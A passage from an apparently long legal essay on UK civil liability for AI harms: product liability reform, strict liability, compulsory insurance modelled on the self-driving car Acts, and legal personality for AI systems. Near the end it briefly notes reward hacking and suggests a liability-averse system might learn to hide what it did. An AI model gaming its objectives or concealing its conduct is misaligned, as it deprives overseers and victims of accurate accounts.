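Under strict liability for operators, the bank would pay even if it had imposed the cap. The fund would still have to prove causation, which would be harder if several banks' systems had learned the same trick and no single bank's selling was enough to crash the price. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the "material contribution" approach applies where each defendant has breached a duty of care. Under a strict rule there might be no such breach, so the approach might not help, and Parliament would have to decide whether each bank owed the whole loss or a share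 of it.

### The Consumer Protection Act 1987

The 1987 Act is Britain's main example of the product liability model that Hodge mentioned. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The producer has a defence if it could not have been expected to discover the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It also has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. A developer could use this second defence if its system became defective through learning after it was supplied.

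The Taskforce thinks the Act covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product. According to CMS, pure software, including chatbots, falls outside it. On this reading, the Act covers a household robot but not a downloaded trading program. The Act also covers only death, personal injury and some property damage, so the pension fund would have no claim under it even if the bank's system were part of a tangible product.

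The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, which closes on 14 January 2027, and expects to publish a final report in late 2027. Its *Product liability* provisionally proposes extending the definition of a product to software and AI systems, however they are delivered. Judges could presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult, unless the producer showed otherwise. Victims could also claim for destroyed or corrupted data.

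These changes would help people injured by AI products, but none of the Commission's listed key proposals extends the Act to pure economic loss. The government may have to face that problem when it deals with hacking. Martin (2026) reported in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that ministers would consult in 2027 on who should be liable for such breaches, building on the Commission's work. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion, by one estimate. Much of the loss from an attack like that is lost business, with no injury or physical damage.

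### Two European directives

The EU has dropped the liability directive that Hodge described in Leicester, including its presumption of a causal link, as Mishcon de Reya note. But it has revised its Product Liability Directive, on which Britain based the 1987 Act. According to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the new version, which applies to products put on the market after that date. It covers software, including AI, whether or not it comes in a physical product. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

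The revised directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used only for work. The law firm Freshfields points out that it also treats psychological harm as a separate kind of damage. It does not cover pure economic loss, so a French pension fund in the same position as the British one would get no compensation under it. The directive will not be law in Great Britain, but British developers that sell to EU customers will have to take account of it.

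### Should judges or Parliament decide?

In 2019 Hodge said that judges lacked the "institutional competence" to build a liability regime for financial technology. In London he was a little more cautious, saying that it was "probably" not practicable, but he now said that judges lacked the constitutional competence and the resources. More money and expert advice would improve judges' institutional competence, meaning their ability to do the job well, but would not give them the constitutional authority to make the policy.

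If the fund sued and the judges created a new strict liability, they would be making a rule for the whole market after hearing from only one fund and one bank. The rule would normally apply to trades that other banks had already made, whereas Parliament can choose a starting date. In *Cambridge Water*, the Law Lords thought it generally better for Parliament, rather than the courts, to impose strict liability for high-risk activities.

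Hodge also doubted that judges could adapt contract law far enough. In London he discussed *Quoine*, which the Singapore judges had decided the month before. He was not confident that equity could accommodate autonomous computer trading, and he thought that legislation would probably be needed. He also quoted Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century judge, who believed that merchants need a certain rule more than they need any particular one. A statute could provide that certainty before a large loss occurred.

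Dunkley thought judges were being optimistic if they expected Parliament to act before cases forced the courts to, and that if judges lacked the ability to deal with these questions, they would have to develop it. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary, similarly predicts that disputes will probably reach the courts long before any comprehensive liability regime is in place.

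Parliament has been slow to legislate on liability, which supports their argument. The Law Commission first reported on defective products nearly 50 years ago, and the Act followed about a decade later. More than seven years after the Edinburgh lecture, Parliament has not passed a general law on liability for AI. But judges have been slow too, because they can decide only disputes that people bring to court and don't settle. According to CMS, the Taskforce's draft acknowledged a lack of precedent on harm from AI.

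The Taskforce expects judges to adapt existing law "incrementally by analogy", as A&O Shearman puts it. One example is the "non-delegable" duty that a hospital owes its patients, which it can't escape by giving the work to someone else. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce thinks a hospital is likely to be liable if AI causes harm from which the hospital had to protect a patient, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing its use. This is close to strict liability for operators, and judges could impose it without a new statute.

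It wouldn't help the pension fund, because a bank owes strangers no such duty. To compensate the fund, judges would have to abandon a long-standing limit on claims for financial loss and decide the scope of the new liability. Hodge's case for legislation is convincing for such claims but much weaker for ordinary negligence, where judges can achieve a lot by extending existing rules.

Hodge suggested using a regulatory sandbox to prepare the legislation. The FCA introduced the idea in 2015 so that companies could try out financial products on a small scale, under supervision and with money set aside to compensate customers. Hodge illustrated its value with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw within 24 hours because people worked out how to make it send racist messages. He thought a sandbox could also be used to analyse transactions and test draft rules on contract, tort and property.

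Live tests would reveal little about the rule that the pension fund needs. They are small by design, and the customers in them have agreed to take part, whereas the fund lost an enormous amount and had agreed to nothing. Tests could show whether banks keep good enough records for an outsider to trace a loss to a particular system. It would probably be more useful to apply each draft rule to the trades from a real market crash, to see who would have had to pay and whether they could have afforded it.

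## Could compulsory insurance, or making the machine a legal person, pay the victims?

Making somebody liable does little for a victim if the defendant has no money. Many drivers could never afford to compensate a person they had permanently disabled, so Parliament has required drivers to carry insurance since 1930. In Edinburgh, Hodge looked at how Parliament had adapted that system for self-driving cars and asked whether something similar could work in finance. He also raised the stranger idea of making the machine a legal person, which might then hold the insurance itself.

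### How the law treats self-driving cars

Hodge's model was Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself on a road in Great Britain, the insurer must pay for any death, injury or property damage that results. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless.

Hodge told his audience that the owner pays if the car is uninsured, but under the Act the owner pays only if the law exempted the vehicle from compulsory insurance, as it does for some public bodies and for vehicles in the service of the Crown. Victims of ordinary uninsured drivers can go to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy. In December 2025, when the government published the call for evidence *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, it was still working with the Bureau on a way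 to compensate people hit by uninsured self-driving cars.

The insurer may not have to bear the cost in the end. Suppose a self-driving car swerves at a shadow and breaks a cyclist's leg, and the insurer agrees to pay £60,000. Under section 5 of the Act, anyone else who was liable to the cyclist becomes liable to the insurer instead. The insurer can sue the manufacturer if the car was defective, or another driver whose carelessness contributed. It can't recover more than that person would have owed the cyclist, and if nobody else was liable, it bears the whole loss.

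Companies that can afford engineers and lawyers therefore argue with each other about defects and causation, and the cyclist doesn't have to wait for the result.

If the cyclist was partly to blame, the cyclist receives less compensation. The usual rules on shared blame compare one person's fault with another's, so Parliament chose to treat the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. This avoids having to decide whether a car can be at fault.

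If owners are hurt because they tampered with the software or ignored a safety-critical update, their policy may let the insurer refuse to pay them. The insurer must still pay a stranger who was hurt, but can then recover the money from the owner if the policy provides for it.

### A scheme with no cars to cover

Part 1 took effect on 21 April 2021, after Hodge gave the Edinburgh lecture. James Goudkamp, a tort scholar, describes the Act as by far the most significant British development on civil liability for automated vehicles, but it applies only to vehicles that the transport secretary has put on an official list. The list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain*, was still empty in May 2026.

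The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the rule that the insurer pays first, but replaces the list with a system for authorising vehicles. It also changes the test of whether a car was driving itself. At present, a court must ask whether anyone was controlling the car or needed to monitor it. Under the new test, it would ask whether an authorised self-driving feature was engaged, which should be easier to establish from the car's data.

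These amendments had not taken effect by July 2026, when the official text of Part 1, *Automated vehicles*, still had the old wording. According to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, most of the 2024 Act's provisions on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, but much of the wider framework still depends on further regulations.

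London's first robotaxi service, which Uber and the British company Wayve opened on 3 September, did not use the new permits. Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A human driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. No fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe by October, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The scheme Hodge wanted to borrow from has therefore probably never paid a claim.

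### Why Hodge rejected a levy

Hodge dismissed a fund like New Zealand's for financial technology because economic losses could be much larger than the sums such a scheme pays for injuries.

This is a good objection to a fund that promises to pay every loss in full, but a weaker one to a fund with a limit. Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which financial firms pay for through a levy, repays a bank's customers up to £120,000 each if the bank fails. Even compulsory motor insurance relies on the levy-funded Motor Insurers' Bureau.

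But a limit of £120,000 would cover almost none of the £500 million that the pension fund lost in the earlier example. A levy may also make careful banks pay for reckless ones, whereas an insurer can charge a reckless bank more or refuse to cover it. Hodge did not mention this advantage, but it seems a better reason to prefer insurance than the size of the losses, which is a problem for insurers too.

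### How much insurance?

Hodge saw "scope" for compulsory insurance that would pay without proof of fault, as it does for driverless cars, but he did not know how much cover the law could sensibly require. He pointed out that motorists need only £1.2 million of cover for property damage. The 2018 Act uses the same limit for driverless cars, though it sets no limit for death or injury.

The £1.2 million limit is 0.24% of £500 million. It applies to each accident, however many people's property is damaged. If Parliament set the same limit for market crashes, 400 investors who lost money in one crash would get an average of at most £3,000 each.

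Parliament could choose a higher figure. Operators of British nuclear power stations must have cover for hundreds of millions of pounds. But there are few such operators, and a specialist regulator licenses every site. Hodge asked how many insurers would cover financial technology "in the absence of product standardisation and a legal certification process". The 2024 Act is meant to provide such a process for cars. Simmons & Simmons report that the government's draft safety principles would require an authorised vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. An equivalent standard for a trading system is much harder to define, since a careful and competent trader also loses money and causes losses to others.

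Financial losses are also hard to insure because they tend to happen together. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a trading system with a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing a £500 million loss. Insurers should expect an average of one such loss a year, so they need about £500,000 from each firm, plus their costs and profit. If the failures are independent, more than four will happen in the same year only about once in 270 years, and insurers can hold reserves for that. But if the systems have all learned the same strategy and fail together, insurers may pay nothing for centuries and then owe £500 billion at once, which they could not pay even though the average annual loss is the same.

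Real trading systems presumably fall between these two cases. The herding that Hodge described in the same lecture would move them closer to the second, and it is also the most likely way for them to harm outsiders such as the pension fund.

Copying the 2018 Act would also probably leave an insurer that paid the pension fund with nobody to sue. An insurer that has paid a cyclist can sue a manufacturer because the manufacturer was already liable to the cyclist, but neither the bank nor the developer owed the fund anything under existing law. Premiums would then have to cover the whole cost, and a developer that had built a dangerous system might pay nothing unless insurers charged its customers more for cover.

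For losses above the limit, the fund would again have to sue in negligence, where its claim is weak. Parliament would need to make the bank or the developer liable for the rest, so it would still have to choose among the rules that compulsory insurance might have seemed to make unnecessary.

### Are insurers willing to cover AI?

The recent evidence comes mostly from the United States, and it mainly supports Hodge's doubts. Insurers used to cover AI without mentioning it, because their policies on cyber attacks or professional mistakes were broad enough to include it. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers now mention AI explicitly, sometimes to cover it but more often to exclude it.

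Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers had asked for them, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. LaPorte (2026) writes in the opinion piece *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway are among the insurers with approval.

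These exclusions matter less to the pension fund than they might seem, because general liability policies mostly cover injuries and damaged property, and a trading system need not be generative. The insurer Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion is more relevant. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes it as an exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and people who manage money for others. A bank whose policy contains that exclusion could be uninsured for the kind of loss that worried Hodge.

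However, an insurer's approval to use an exclusion doesn't mean that every customer has accepted it. Jones Day (2026), a law firm advising policyholders, thought existing policies might still cover many AI losses, including the cost of a supply chain stopping because a logistics platform had failed. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a prediction that some insurers will take advantage of the uncertainty by covering AI for an extra premium, which could start a specialist market.

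A compulsory scheme could restrict these insurers' exclusions. Under the 2018 Act, a policy can't exclude the insurer's liability to a stranger, so an absolute AI exclusion would have no effect against an injured cyclist. But the Act doesn't force anyone to sell a policy. If Parliament required cover for trading systems, insurers could in effect ban the systems by refusing to sell it. Some people might welcome that as a sign that the systems were too dangerous to use, but insurers might equally refuse because they had too little data to set a price.

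The Law Commission adds that uncertainty about the law makes insurance harder to get, and that without cover, victims may go unpaid or need help at public expense. An insurer can't easily price a liability when nobody knows who would be liable or for what. This is a reason to decide the liability rule first and design the insurance around it.

### Making the machine a legal person

Hodge admitted that legal personality for a computer sounded far-fetched, but he saw no reason in principle why the law could not create it. The Edinburgh lecture contains a rough design:

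1. The machine would become a legal person when somebody registered it, much as a company does.
2. A financial institution could own the machine. The machine could in turn own intellectual property, including anything it created.
3. The law would require the machine or its owner to insure against the machine's liability to outsiders in tort or restitution.
4. The institution's licence, or general regulatory law, could make the institution responsible for malfunctions, for example if it had helped to design the algorithm.

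He gave three precedents. English law has long allowed an office to be a "corporation sole", a legal person separate from whoever holds it. A bishop's office, for instance, can own land, which passes to the next bishop without a transfer. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords treated a company as separate from the bootmaker who owned nearly all of it. And in *Bumper Development Corporation v Commissioner of Police* (1991), the Court of Appeal allowed a ruined Hindu temple, "little more than a pile of stones" in Hodge's words, to claim back a bronze idol because the temple was a legal person in India.

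The precedents prove his point about principle, because they show that a legal person does not need a mind. They are less useful as a guide to compensation, because the temple was claiming property and nobody was trying to make it pay for anything. All three also had people to act for them, and a registered machine would need somebody to instruct its lawyers and renew its insurance.

Lord Hodge called legal personality for AI an option to explore. Neither he nor the Supreme Court recommended it, despite one headline that the Court "recommends" it.

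### A legal person with no money

The obvious objection to making the machine a legal person is the Law Commission's warning that developers might use AI systems as "liability shields" to avoid being held accountable. *Salomon* illustrates the danger. When the bootmaker's company failed owing money to its suppliers, the Lords held that he did not have to pay its debts, and the suppliers got nothing.

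Suppose the bank in the earlier example had registered its trading system as a legal person, with £1.2 million of insurance and no other assets, and Parliament had made the system strictly liable. The pension fund wins its case for £500 million but collects only £1.2 million. If the bank has limited liability, as a company's shareholders do, it loses the software but keeps any profits it has already taken out. The fund would have recovered far more under a rule that made the bank directly liable.

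Hodge's insurance requirement therefore answers the objection only to the extent that the policy covers the loss. Parliament could also require the machine to hold capital, but the Law Commission thinks it would be complicated to give an AI system enough funds to make it meaningfully accountable. The bank would have to provide the money anyway.

Hodge's suggestion about licences is more promising, but much depends on the details. The word "malfunction" doesn't easily fit a trading system that did what it had learned to do and made money. A bank that bought its system from a developer could also argue that it had no part in the design, though Hodge gave involvement in the design only as an example of when a firm might be responsible. A duty under a licence is normally owed to the regulator. The FCA can sometimes order a company to compensate investors for market abuse, as it did with Tesco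 in 2017, but investors can't compel it to do so.

A better-drafted licence could fully answer the objection about shields by making the bank pay victims for everything the machine's insurance did not cover. But the bank would then be strictly liable for its system's trades, and it is hard to see what victims would gain from the machine being a legal person. A public register of systems, their owners and their insurers might help victims find the right defendant, but cars already have such a register without being legal persons.

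### The Law Commission's arguments

The Law Commission lists three reasons for giving AI systems legal personality. It might fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and encourage AI systems to develop safely to avoid liability themselves.

The second reason is hard to distinguish from the objection about shields. A developer that doesn't have to worry about liability may well innovate more, but only because somebody else bears the losses. Companies have had limited liability on similar grounds for well over a century, and the Commission notes that in return they must register, file accounts and disclose who controls them. It thinks AI systems would probably need similar rules. Those rules mostly help people who can choose whether to deal with a company, and the pension fund never chose to deal with the bank's machine.

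The third reason assumes that a system would care about being sued. It would care only if its training had made it care, and that training might go wrong. The Commission itself describes "reward hacking", in which a system achieves its goal in a way its developers did not intend. A system that had learned to avoid liability might become more careful or better at hiding what it had done.

Filling gaps is the most serious of the three. If a machine were a legal person, it could commit a tort, and its owner could be vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee's torts. The manufacturer in the earlier example might then have to pay its rival for what its purchasing system did.

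However, a court would still have to find in the system the knowledge and intention that nobody at the manufacturer had. Parliament would have to provide that certain patterns in the system's behaviour counted as an intention. If it was willing to do so, it could attribute the intention directly to the manufacturer. Negligence would raise a similar question. The Commission asks whether a court should compare an AI system with a reasonable human professional when the system may be much better at some tasks and much worse at others.

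In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the autonomy of robots raised the question of a new category of legal person. A group of experts replied in an open letter that creating one would be ethically and legally inappropriate, and the Commission reports that no further steps followed. In its 2025 paper, the Commission makes no proposals and says it is not clear that any current AI system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality. It mentions autonomy, awareness and intentionality as possible thresholds, and thinks a spam filter should not qualify.

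AI agents have become considerably more capable since then, but capability is probably not the right test for Hodge's purpose of compensating victims. A victim is much more likely to be paid if the defendant is a crude trading program with £500 million of insurance than if it is a sophisticated one with none.
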